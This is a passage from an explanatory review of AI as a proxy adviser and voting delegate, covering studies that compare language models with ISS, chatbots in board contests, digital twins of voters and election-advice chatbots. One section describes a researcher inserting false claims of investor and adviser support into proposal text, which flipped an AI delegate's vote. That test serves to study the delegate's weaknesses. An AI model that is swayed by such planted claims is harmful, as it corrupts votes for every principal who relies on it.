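| Llama, with Glass Lewis's guidelines, compared with Glass Lewis | 64.4% |
| Qwen3, proposal and arguments only | 31.7% |
| Qwen3, with ISS's guideline | 66.3% |

The model was trained on text written after these votes, so its training data might have included some of the results. Lee and Souther told it to use only information from before the company's proxy statement. They also tested it with the names of all organisations removed from the text, and its agreement with ISS stayed about the same.

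An adviser that always answered "For" would have matched ISS more often than Llama did without guidelines, because ISS backed 74.1 percent of the 5,185 proposals. Llama backed about 87 percent of them. It opposed only 280 of the roughly 1,340 proposals that ISS opposed, or about one in five.

Even with the guidelines, Llama did not beat the simple rule of always answering "For." ISS generally opposed the 619 proposals for which it had no guideline. If it opposed at least half of them, it must have backed at least 77 percent of the proposals with guidelines. Always answering "For" would have matched ISS on that share, while Llama matched it on 75.0 percent. Agreement rates mislead here for the same reason they do with robo-voting.

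The guidelines made Llama's departures from ISS more balanced. Without them, it leaned heavily toward "For", backing about 1,060 proposals that ISS opposed and opposing about 400 that ISS backed. With them, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common at companies that hadn't disclosed hiring a governance consultant, occurring on 12.3 and 13.0 percent of proposals. A fund that voted this way would back about as many proposals as ISS does but disagree with ISS on about a quarter of votes.

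Without guidelines, Qwen3, a newer and larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched ISS on 31.7 percent of proposals, not much better than the 26 percent it would have reached by opposing everything. Llama's agreement rate was so much higher that the two models must have given opposite advice on at least 40 percent of the proposals. Two investors who asked different models could therefore have received very different advice. With ISS's guidelines, the gap between the models' agreement rates fell to 9 points, so written rules probably brought their advice closer together.

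### What counts as an error

Some of the disagreements come from ISS or its guidelines rather than from the model's mistakes. In several early years, ISS opposed proposals that its guidelines required it to support without exception. The guidelines also became vaguer. The share that called for a case-by-case decision rose from about 15 percent in 2010 to about 45 percent in 2021, and agreement was lowest on the proposals they covered. Under a case-by-case guideline, the model and ISS can both apply the rule correctly and still disagree.

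ISS may also know things that aren't in the proxy statement. Lee and Souther looked at 507 proposals at companies that had disclosed hiring a governance consultant, who can help management deal with proxy advisers. ISS opposed a proposal that Llama supported in 19.9 percent of these cases, compared with 12.3 percent at other companies. Management opposes nearly all shareholder proposals, so the difference favours management. This is consistent with consultants winning favourable advice, but companies that hire them also write longer arguments against proposals and may give ISS more information. Lee and Souther don't claim to know which explanation is right. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, they recommend using AI to check proxy advisers, not to replace them.

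Shareholders' votes offer another yardstick. The table shows the average support for proposals, according to what ISS and Llama recommended.

| | Llama: For | Llama: Against |
|---|---|---|
| ISS backed the proposal | 40.2% | 33.9% |
| ISS opposed the proposal | 12.9% | 9.2% |

Proposals that Llama recommended supporting received 4 to 6 points more support than others with the same ISS recommendation. The relationship held after Lee and Souther controlled for characteristics of the company and the proposal's sponsor. It also held in nearly all their tests on mutual funds that had departed from ISS on more than 5 percent of votes, which presumably rely more on their own judgment. The model's advice therefore contains some information about shareholders' preferences that ISS's advice doesn't. But ISS's recommendation was associated with a larger difference in support, 25 to 27 points, partly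 because many shareholders follow it.

Llama's support for an environmental or social proposal also predicted more severe environmental and social incidents at the company in the following year, while ISS's support didn't. Neither predicted governance incidents. Lee and Souther report removing company names to test agreement with ISS, but knowledge of later events could also help a model predict votes and incidents.

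These yardsticks measure different things. A model that follows ISS's guidelines perfectly may disagree with ISS's actual advice, and one that predicts the average shareholder's vote may be wrong for a fund with unusual views. Measuring fidelity requires comparing the model's votes with those of the principal who uses it. A model that imitated ISS's advice perfectly would reproduce the slant that Matsusaka and Shu found in it.

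### Advice trained on share prices

Advice can also be judged by what happens to the company's value. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built with that measure in mind. It uses statistical models that learn from data about the proposal and the company, such as who sponsored the proposal and how the company has performed. It is not a chatbot and doesn't read the arguments on each side.

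Bakker and colleagues measure a proposal's effect by the change in the share price over the three days around the meeting, excluding the part explained by general market movements. This works badly for most proposals, because investors expect the result and the price already reflects it. The study therefore uses only proposals that passed or failed by a small margin. The outcome of a close vote is hard to predict, and a proposal that just passed should be much like one that just failed.

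The system predicts how the share price will move if a proposal passes and how it will move if the proposal fails. Bakker and colleagues trained one set of models on proposals that had passed and another on proposals that had failed. Each set contains a neural network and two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. A further model learned how best to combine their predictions. For example, if the system predicts a 0.8 percent gain from passing a proposal and a 0.3 percent loss from rejecting it, it recommends voting in favour.

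The researchers retrained the models every year on past data only, to keep knowledge of the future out of the test. They then tested the combined system on votes from 2020 to 2024, which it hadn't seen. Share prices did about 1 percentage point better when the result of the vote matched the system's recommendation than when it didn't. There was no comparable gain when the result matched the proxy advisers' recommendations. Companies where the vote matched the system's recommendation also had faster growth in sales, profit margins and labour productivity a year later.

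The system's recommendations agreed with the vote result in 53 percent of cases, with Glass Lewis's advice in 50 percent and with ISS's advice in 28 percent. Both advisers backed shareholder proposals much more often than the system did, and shareholders backed management's proposals more often than the system did. Bakker and colleagues conclude that shareholders are better than ISS at recognising proposals that add value.

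That conclusion depends on the system being right. A gain of 1 point is an average, so many individual recommendations could still be wrong. Close votes are also a small and contentious part of all ballots. A three-day price change reflects what investors believed a proposal would do, which may differ from its later effects. If many investors followed the system, fewer votes would be close and investors would expect the results, so the price reactions the system learned from would no longer be a good guide.

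The system's errors may also be spread differently from a proxy adviser's. Bakker and colleagues found that ISS and Glass Lewis decide largely by the type of proposal, while the system gives more weight to the company's finances. An adviser that misjudges a type of proposal repeats the mistake at every company that votes on one. The system's mistakes would vary more across companies, but every investor who used it would make the same ones.

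Maximising value is a suitable goal only for principals who want it. Bakker and colleagues note that some shareholders accept a lower return for environmental or social reasons. For these shareholders, they present the system's advice as a benchmark for measuring what such votes cost, not as a recommendation to follow.

### Chatbots in contested board elections

J.P. Morgan can afford to build its own system, but Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026), in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, expect that most small and midsize investment firms can't. They expect those that want AI's help to use the same public chatbots as everyone else. All three work for Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy with clients in contested elections, so they have a commercial interest in persuading companies that chatbots' recommendations matter.

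In a contested election, an activist investor proposes directors to replace some of the company's candidates. Estin and colleagues selected contests from 2023 to 2025 and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in each. A "split" recommendation backs at least one candidate from each side.

| Source of advice | Company | Activist | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37% | 51% | 12% |
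| Claude | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| Perplexity | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| Chatbots combined | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| ISS, three-year average | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis, three-year average | 55% | 42% | 3% |

Estin and colleagues emphasise that the chatbots backed companies 37 percent of the time and ISS 56 percent. The comparison is misleading because ISS's figure is an average over three years of contests, while the chatbots' figure covers only the selected ones. On the selected contests, the two proxy advisers backed the company 50 and 31 percent of the time, so the chatbots fall between them. Much of the apparent bias toward activists may therefore come from the choice of contests. The 37 percent figure also isn't a simple average of the four chatbots, which would be 33 percent.

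The chatbots were still less favourable to companies than shareholders were. Companies kept all their seats in 59 percent of the selected contests. But the chatbots differed too much from one another to be described as having one AI bias. Perplexity was nearly twice as likely as Gemini to recommend full support for the company.

Answers also changed when Estin and colleagues asked the same chatbot again at other times and from other places. In 38 percent of the contests, a chatbot changed its recommendation at least once. Random changes partly cancel out in the total if 10,000 investors each consult the chatbot, but if a fund manager consults it once and votes for 10,000 clients, a wrong answer affects all of their votes.

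### How AI can repeat the advisers' advice

The chatbots' stated reasons suggest that much of their advice came from the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis. Proxy advisers' support was the most common reason for backing a company, cited in 71 percent of such answers and in nearly all of Claude's. It was the second most common reason for backing an activist, at 58 percent, after the company's poor share price performance, at 73 percent.

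A small calculation shows how this could affect a vote. Suppose that 10,000 investors each ask a chatbot about a contest in which one side is clearly better. The chatbot adopts ISS's position 60 percent of the time. Otherwise it makes its own judgement, which is right 70 percent of the time. Assume, generously, that these judgements are independent.

| ISS's recommendation | Investors who vote for the better side |
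|---|---|
| Right | 8,800 |
| Wrong | 2,800 |

The majority is right only when ISS is right, even though the investors receive different answers and their votes look independent. With no ISS recommendation to copy, about 7,000 of the 10,000 would choose the better side in each vote. Investors who leave ISS for a chatbot can therefore keep making ISS's mistakes without paying for its reports or knowing that they rely on them.

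The calculation assumes that ISS's recommendation changes the chatbot's answer. The percentages can't prove this, because a chatbot may reach a view for other reasons and then cite the advisers in support. Estin and colleagues also ran their test after the contests were over, so the chatbots could find the advisers' positions online. An investor who asked before ISS published its report would get an answer that its recommendation on that contest could not have influenced.

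A model can also learn an adviser's approach during training. ISS sells its recommendations only to clients, and Lee and Souther consider it unlikely that Llama saw many of them, but ISS's guidelines and a good deal of commentary on them are public. In an earlier version of their study, they told the model that it was an analyst at ISS, and several results were stronger than when they gave it a general role. They suggest that naming ISS drew the model closer to ISS's practices. A firm like J.P. Morgan can hide ISS's recommendations from its staff, but it can't easily remove what a general-purpose language model has already learned about ISS.

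Shared sources can have a similar effect without any proxy adviser. Press releases, including copies on automated websites, made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, while major business newspapers and broadcasters made up 6 percent. A misleading press release could therefore affect the answers of several separately trained chatbots at once.

### Instructions and altered proposals

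In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes trying to build both a personal delegate and an imitation of ISS. For the personal delegate, he worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write down his views on corporate governance. He then gave the delegate a politically charged proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting against it, for the reasons Hall would have given. This tests fidelity directly, which the larger studies do not, but it covers only one principal and one proposal.

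To imitate ISS, Hall wrote instructions for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, based on ISS's principles, and compared its answers with ISS's recommendations on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the two agreed on over 90 percent. That is far above Lee and Souther's 75 percent, though Hall used a newer model. He also looked for instructions that worked well on these 35 proposals, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower. Even without that problem, 32 matches out of 35 would be compatible with a true rate of about 78 to 97 percent.

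Small changes to the instructions noticeably affected the recommendations. Agreement with ISS shifted when Hall's instructions emphasised "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", for example. Lee and Souther found a smaller effect: changing Llama's role from proxy adviser to fund manager lowered agreement by about 3 points. Hall argues that a firm can't escape ideology by handing its votes to an AI system, because somebody still has to choose the principles the system follows. A manager who writes one set of instructions for all its funds makes that choice for every investor in them.

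Hall also found that changes to a proposal's text could reverse the recommendation even when the proposal still asked the company to do the same thing. His personal delegate switched from opposing the Microsoft proposal to supporting it after he added false claims that large investors and both proxy advisers supported it. The imitation of ISS was harder to persuade than the same model without ISS's principles, but it changed its advice on a proposal about diversity reporting at Disney after Hall added a passage about its importance to institutional investors. The Microsoft trial is also some evidence that chatbots respond to the advisers' positions, though Hall didn't test the claim about the advisers separately from the one about investors.

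The alterations were cruder than a real sponsor could easily get away with, and newer models may resist them better. Such alterations would still be a serious source of correlated error, because every shareholder receives the same proposal text. A false claim that deceives a widely used model could change the votes of everyone who relies on it, not just one portfolio. Sponsors and companies therefore have a reason to tailor their text to the models. Hall advises designers to make the AI judge what a proposal would require the company to do and give little weight to claims about who supports it. He also decided not to let his own delegate vote unsupervised.

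## Language models in place of individual voters

Andrew Hall tested his personal delegate against one person's views on one proposal. Other researchers have run similar tests on hundreds or thousands of people, asking a language model to answer as each person and comparing its answers with what that person chose. This measures fidelity directly, which fund voting records can't do. Most wanted to replace or extend opinion polls, but a delegate that cast real votes for thousands of principals could work in much the same way.

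### Telling a model whom to represent

A language model has no information about a particular voter until somebody describes that voter. The simplest approach is to give the model a few demographic facts, such as age, education and region, and instruct it to answer as that person would. Argyle and colleagues did this with the early model GPT-3 in 2023 and called the resulting answers a "silicon sample". A more detailed description can include the person's answers to earlier questions or the transcript of a long interview.

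All of this goes into the text the model reads before answering, and the model stays the same. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on examples of what known people chose. The model learns how people's characteristics relate to their choices, and researchers then use it to predict the choices of people it hasn't seen.

Some studies compare the model's answer for each person with that person's own answer, some compare the totals, and some compare how much the answers vary from person to person.

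### Budget votes in Zurich and policy choices in Brazil

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) used an experiment in which 180 university students in Zurich voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on city projects. The 24 projects differed in district, cost and type (nature, culture or transport). The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2 cast 180 votes each, first in the role of an unspecified student. They then repeated the vote, giving the models a short description of each student's district, favourite type of project and concern about cost, taken from a survey.

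The table shows the results when each voter had to choose five projects. The middle column gives the approximate number of projects that a student and the matching AI voter both chose, converted from the study's overlap score. Two random choices of five would share about one project. The last column compares the overall rankings of the projects using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

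| AI voter | Projects in common, out of five | Agreement between overall rankings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no description | 1.2 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2, with description | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, no description | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, with description | 2.3 | 0.54 |

Even the best AI voter matched fewer than half of a student's choices. Its overall ranking was closer to the students', but the students' rankings under different voting methods agreed with one another much more, at 0.81 on average. The same average was 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2, so the choice of voting method affected the models more than the students.

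The descriptions also introduced a new error, because GPT-4 applied them too literally and favoured each student's own district and favourite category more than the students did. Students gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, which left room for projects that mainly helped others. Without descriptions, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport, perhaps because it associated students with bicycles and buses.

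When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, the students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 usually approved about 5 and LLaMA-2 about 7. Changing the order of the list, or only the projects' ID numbers, also changed the models' overall rankings. The students weren't given a similar test, so the study can't show whether people's rankings would have changed less. But an order effect in a shared delegate is a correlated error, because the delegate gets the same list for every principal.

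Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned six models to predict people's policy choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the two main candidates. The researchers trained each model on the choices and demographic details of half the volunteers, then had it predict the other half's choices from their demographic details, which included political orientation.

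The most accurate model, a small version of LLaMA-2, predicted correctly about 77 percent of the time, and three others did so about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also beat a more demanding baseline, the rule that people always choose the policy of the candidate on their own side. When both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, the models were right 65 to 77 percent of the time.

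Gudiño and colleagues tested the combined result by calculating how often each policy won its pairings. A random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for more of the volunteers raised this to about 75 percent. The predictions helped less with a larger sample, adding only 7 to 10 percentage points when the sample was a quarter of the group.

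This measure shows whether a model ranks the policies correctly, but not whether it gets the margins right. If a model moved every policy's win rate halfway toward 50 percent, its score wouldn't change. But when a ballot is decided by a fixed threshold, the outcome depends on the margin.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis that includes the Brazilian study, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) also built AI versions of Swiss members of parliament from their legislative records. Those from the same party deliberated, and Gudiño-Rosero tested whether their joint statements covered more of the party's internal range of views than its official communications did. This measures how broadly the system represents a party rather than its fidelity to individual voters, since the comparison doesn't use citizens' ballots.

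### Interviews and long questionnaires

The models in Zurich and Brazil had only a few facts about each person, so better information might raise fidelity. In 2024 Park and colleagues built AI versions of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The AI versions reached 85 percent relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy is how often the model matches a person's answers, divided by how often the person gives the same answers when asked again. A later project built AI versions of over 2,000 people from their written answers to more than 500 questions. These matched 72 percent of answers, a relative accuracy of 88 percent, which implies that people repeated their own earlier answers about 82 percent of the time.

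Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, doubted that these results would carry over to new questions. Park's data isn't public, so other researchers can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. Both projects also relied mainly on well-known questions and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, with 1,784 people from the second project. They compared each person's answers with those of a "digital twin", a copy of GPT-4.1 given that person's answers to the 500 questions.

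The accuracy score depended on how far a twin's answer was from the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer one point away scores 0.83. The study also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question, which shows whether the twins' answers reflected differences between people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
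| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Demographics and answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Nearly all the accuracy came from the model's general knowledge of how people answer. Twins given the 500 answers were barely more accurate than twins given only the 14 demographic facts, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 500 answers did raise the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own, which may matter more for voting. If two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4, and anyone above 3 votes in favour, twins that answer 3 and 3 are each one point off, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair casts both votes correctly. Still, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance between people, and the correlation was lower for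 political questions.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model can score well on that measure by predicting which opinions are popular. A delegate that votes for thousands of people on one ballot needs to predict which of them disagree with the majority, and Peng's measure tests that.

The twins' average answer was also inaccurate, differing from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues put at roughly the error from asking only ten people. Averaging more twins wouldn't help, because they share the same error. Switching to other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much either, and the highest correlation from any version was 0.23. The outcomes were mostly attitudes and intentions, not ballots, so these figures don't directly measure voting fidelity.

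### Accurate totals made of inaccurate votes

Models predict votes much more accurately in presidential elections, partly because there are only two main options and a voter's ideology strongly predicts their choice. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used the American National Election Studies, a survey that asks people how they voted. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's small Llama 3.1 predict the votes of 3,793 people in 2012, 1,978 in 2016 and 5,141 in 2020 from each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics.

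Both models' predictions for 2020 were correct about 85 percent of the time. Claude is far more capable than an eight-billion-parameter Llama but did no better, which suggests that the information in the profiles limited accuracy. The table shows Claude's error in predicting each group's Democratic vote share, in percentage points.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
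| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| People with at most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| All voters, size of error only | 2.6 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

Claude got about 17 percent of the 2016 votes wrong, or some 330, but the total was almost perfect because the errors split almost evenly between the two candidates. Claude overstated Republican support among men and Democratic support among women by similar amounts, and the sample had enough men and women for the errors to balance. In an organisation where 80 percent of the voters were men, errors of the same size would have understated Democratic support by about 6 points.

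The total can therefore be right for one electorate and wrong for another, even if the delegate's behaviour doesn't change. A test on a national sample is weak evidence of how well the same delegate would do for a trade union, a city or a company's shareholders. Even the national totals weren't always accurate enough for a close election. An error of 3.1 points in one side's share moves the margin by about 6 points, more than Joe Biden's lead of 4.5 points in the 2020 popular vote.

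Asking each model five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because a model that got a voter wrong usually did so every time. Claude gave the same answer all five times for over 99 percent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent.

Qi and colleagues traced part of the problem to stereotypes. When they told Claude only a voter's gender, it gave the same answer in all 20 attempts for each gender, which made the gap between men and women 18 times as large as the real one. With a full profile, the gap was still more than three times as large as the real one in 2020. Removing gender from the full profile cut Claude's largest gender error by 42 percent, and removing education cut its largest education error by 64 percent. Neither change significantly reduced accuracy. But removing race lowered Claude's estimate of Black voters' support for the Democrats from within 1 point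 of the true figure to 18.5 points below it.

Designers of a delegate therefore have to test how each piece of personal information affects fairness, since neither adding nor withholding information reliably makes the delegate fairer. Telling the model to be fair didn't reliably help either. When Claude was told not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native American voters in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That group had only 89 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the instruction also significantly increased Claude's largest error for any racial group in 2012.

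An earlier study led by Majumdar was more hopeful. According to Qi and colleagues, it found that collective decisions can stay fair despite the models' biases and inconsistencies, because AI choices agreed with human ones more consistently for the group than for individuals. This held for several models and several ways of adding up votes. The two results are compatible if random inconsistencies cancel out but errors shared by a whole group do not.

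### Whose votes go wrong most often

Some groups also get less accurate delegates than others. In Brazil, all six models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people's choices better than those of people without a college education. Gudiño and colleagues had retrained the models on equal numbers of people from each group, so having more liberals in the sample doesn't fully explain the gap. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Models may be less accurate for people with less education because the text they learn from contains fewer of those people's opinions, but neither study tested this explanation.

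Unequal fidelity can change a result even when every error is random, because random errors shrink a group's lead. By Miller's formula, a group keeps 80 percent of its lead if its delegate is right nine times in ten, and 40 percent if it is right seven times in ten. Suppose 40 percent of 5,000 well-represented people and 62 percent of 5,000 poorly represented people back a proposal, so that 5,100 of the 10,000 are in favour. With fidelity of 90 percent for the first group and 70 percent for the second, the expected votes in favour are 2,100 and 2,740, and the proposal fails with 4,840. The second group cared as much and voted in the same numbers, but it lost more of its lead because its delegate was less accurate.

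### Why a narrow spread matters in close votes

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes in Peng and colleagues' study. Peng and colleagues explain that the model starts from its idea of a typical person and doesn't adjust enough when it is given information about a real one. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises a similar result by Bisbee and colleagues, in which AI-generated survey answers matched people's average answers but varied much less. Nearly half of the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions in the AI-generated answers also differed significantly from the real ones, and a third had the wrong sign.

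Researchers call this variance compression. It can change the result of a vote even when the average opinion is right, because a ballot counts how many people are on each side of a line. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and 60 percent of people are on the "for" side. If their delegates keep the average the same but halve the spread, about 69 percent end up on that side. A proposal that needs a two-thirds majority would then pass instead of failing.

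With a simple majority, compression alone turns a narrow win into a comfortable one. The danger is greater when the average is also wrong. Suppose 54 percent of people support a proposal and the delegate shifts everyone against it by 0.35 standard deviations, the typical error among the digital twins. Support falls to 40 percent. If the spread is also halved, support falls to 31 percent, and the wrong result looks so decisive that people are unlikely to ask for a recount.

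Votes can also become too uniform when the model always chooses each person's most likely vote. Suppose 6,000 principals belong to a group in which 55 percent support a proposal, and 4,000 belong to a group in which 30 percent do. The delegate knows only each person's group and these percentages. It can give everyone their group's most likely vote or assign votes at random in proportion to each group's support.

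| How the delegate votes | Individual votes right | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Principals' own votes | 100% | 45% |
| Most likely vote for each person | 61% | 60% |
| Random votes in the right proportions | About 54% | 45% |

Casting each person's most likely vote represents more individuals correctly, but it passes a proposal that most of them oppose. Random votes give the right total but misrepresent more individuals. A delegate can avoid this tradeoff only by learning more about each person.

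GPT-4 showed a similar trade-off in Zurich. Yang and colleagues varied its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At the standard setting of 1, its votes were more alike than the students' votes, but its overall ranking of the projects was closest to theirs. At 1.5, its votes varied much more and its ranking was slightly further from the students'. The extra variety came from chance, since raising the temperature gave the model no new information about what each student wanted.

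A polling researcher can avoid the problem by adding up probabilities instead of votes. If a model gives each of 100 people a 55 percent chance of voting "for", the estimate is 55 votes. *General Decision Models* (2026) does this with models that produce a probability for each option without writing an answer, so very large simulations take little compute. It simulated about 330,000 American voters in the 2024 election using their state, five demographic facts and recent social media posts. Its models predicted state winners about as well as an earlier method in which GPT-4o-mini wrote each vote, but they had the same kind of partisan lean. Predicting state winners is a lenient test because most states aren't close, and a model can pick the right winner while missing the vote share by several points.

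Using a model's probabilities helps only if they are well calibrated. Qi and colleagues tried averaging each model's five answers per voter instead of taking the majority, and for Claude this changed no group's result by more than 1.5 points. Claude nearly always gave the same answer each time, so its estimated probabilities were almost all 0 or 1. A legal ballot also usually can't be 55 percent in favour, so a delegate casting one vote for each person still has to choose.

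### Chatbots as voting advisers

In the work described so far, a model tries to reproduce a person's vote. Voters can also ask a chatbot which party suits them, much as a fund asks a proxy adviser. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey taken before the Dutch general election of October 2025. In it, 17 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 6 percent of older people.

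The Dutch data protection authority tested such advice shortly before that election (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). It built voter profiles from the policy statements in two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, to match the positions of the various parties, so the best answer for each profile was known in advance. It then gave the profiles to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat) and asked each for the three best parties.

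The chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in over 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 percent, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports 30 percent for the far-right PVV and 25 percent for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. If equal numbers of profiles had matched each of ten parties, a perfect adviser would have ranked one of any two given parties first in 20 percent of cases.

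The authority called this a vacuum cleaner effect. The chatbots mostly recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for progressive profiles and the PVV for conservative ones, even when another party on the same side was a better match. Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that centrist parties got very few recommendations, although they had an equal share of the profiles. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) names the Christian Democratic Appeal and the left-leaning Denk among the parties that the chatbots almost never suggested.

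These errors are correlated, because the chatbots would have steered people who agreed with the Christian Democrats away from that party, whichever way those people leaned. If a tenth of all voters followed a chatbot, and the chatbots redirected every supporter of a party that would otherwise have won 10 percent of the vote, the party would lose 1 percentage point, or one or two of the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house. Shifts that small can matter in coalition negotiations. The profiles were artificial, though, and real voters might mention loyalties, candidates or issues that would change the chatbots' answers.

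Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, instead gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 real people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. On taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, the model received each voter's position, from 1 to 11, and how important the issue was to them, from 1 to 5. The model then had to name the party each person should vote for.

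The benchmark was a calculation like those behind traditional voting aids. It scores each party by

−Σ w × |x − z|,

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to experts and w is the importance the voter gives the issue. The sum covers all three issues, and the party with the score closest to zero wins. Suppose a voter is at 10 on immigration, 6 on climate and 5 on taxes, with importance 5, 2 and 3. A party at 8, 7 and 6 scores −15, and a party at 11, 10 and 3 scores −19, so the benchmark recommends the first. If a model gave immigration twice the weight the voter did, the scores would be −25 and −24, and it would recommend the second.

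Gemini agreed with the benchmark for just under 70 percent of voters. In just over half of cases, it recommended a party closer to the voter's views than the one they had chosen, and in about 12 percent it recommended one further away. The improvement was largest for people with little education or interest in politics. But Gemini recommended the party the person had voted for only about a third of the time, so its fidelity would have been very low if it had cast the votes itself. People also vote on leaders, loyalty and issues outside these three, so much of the mismatch may come from information the model didn't have. Gemini was also asked whom people should support, not whom they would support, which makes it closer to a trustee than to a copy of the voter.

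The errors favoured some parties over others. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the sample, though the benchmark matched only about 19 percent with it and 15 percent had voted for it. It recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent under the benchmark. It almost never recommended the BSW, a smaller party that combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the benchmark matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the people whom the benchmark matched with Die Linke.

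Atkinson and Saproza can't say why. The AfD may appear more often in the model's training text, Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, or it may weigh the issues in its own way, as in the example above. In both the Dutch and German results, the models tended to send people to a large, widely discussed party on their own side, although the Dutch chatbots favoured both ends of the spectrum and Gemini shifted people on the left toward the centre. This shared tendency would fit the training-text explanation, but the studies used different models, profiles and benchmarks.

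Traditional voting aids can also be biased, because their designers choose the issues and the formula, but users can inspect both and object. With a chatbot, neither the voter nor a party it doesn't recommend can see how the model weighed the issues, and the developer can change the recommendations for everyone by updating the model.

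## AI representatives that copy, judge or deliberate

The models that stood in for Zurich students and American voters were meant to copy the vote each person would cast. An AI representative can also act as a trustee, or debate with other people's representatives and help settle on a common position. Each role has a different benchmark for fidelity. A copy should match the principal's own vote, and a trustee should match the vote the principal would cast if better informed. For a representative that deliberates, Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the group should reach the same decision as it would have if the principal had taken part.

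### Copying compared with judging

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the first two roles on 15 US policy issues. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) vote for each of them. Experts disagree on ten of the issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and largely agree on the other five, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. Each issue had two opposite wordings.

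To copy a person, the model predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good the person's life would be if the proposal passed and if it failed, in both the short and the long term. The total for each outcome was

α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score,

where α is the weight on the short term. The trustee voted for the outcome with the higher total. In a second version, the model scored six five-year periods and the researchers discounted the later ones.

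One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored the short-term outcome at 55 if universal healthcare passed and 75 if it failed, and the long-term outcome at 70 if it passed and 50 if it failed. Claude would therefore vote "no" if the short term got more than half the weight and "yes" if it got less.

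For Margaret, a conservative in poor health who supports her family, the weights made no difference. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance, but it scored the pension as better for her in both the short term (85 against 50) and the long term (90 against 40). Margaret may know that she would gain from the pension and still oppose it on principle, in which case the trustee is overriding her values rather than correcting a mistake.

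The table shows average support across the four models, with the trustees weighted toward the long term.

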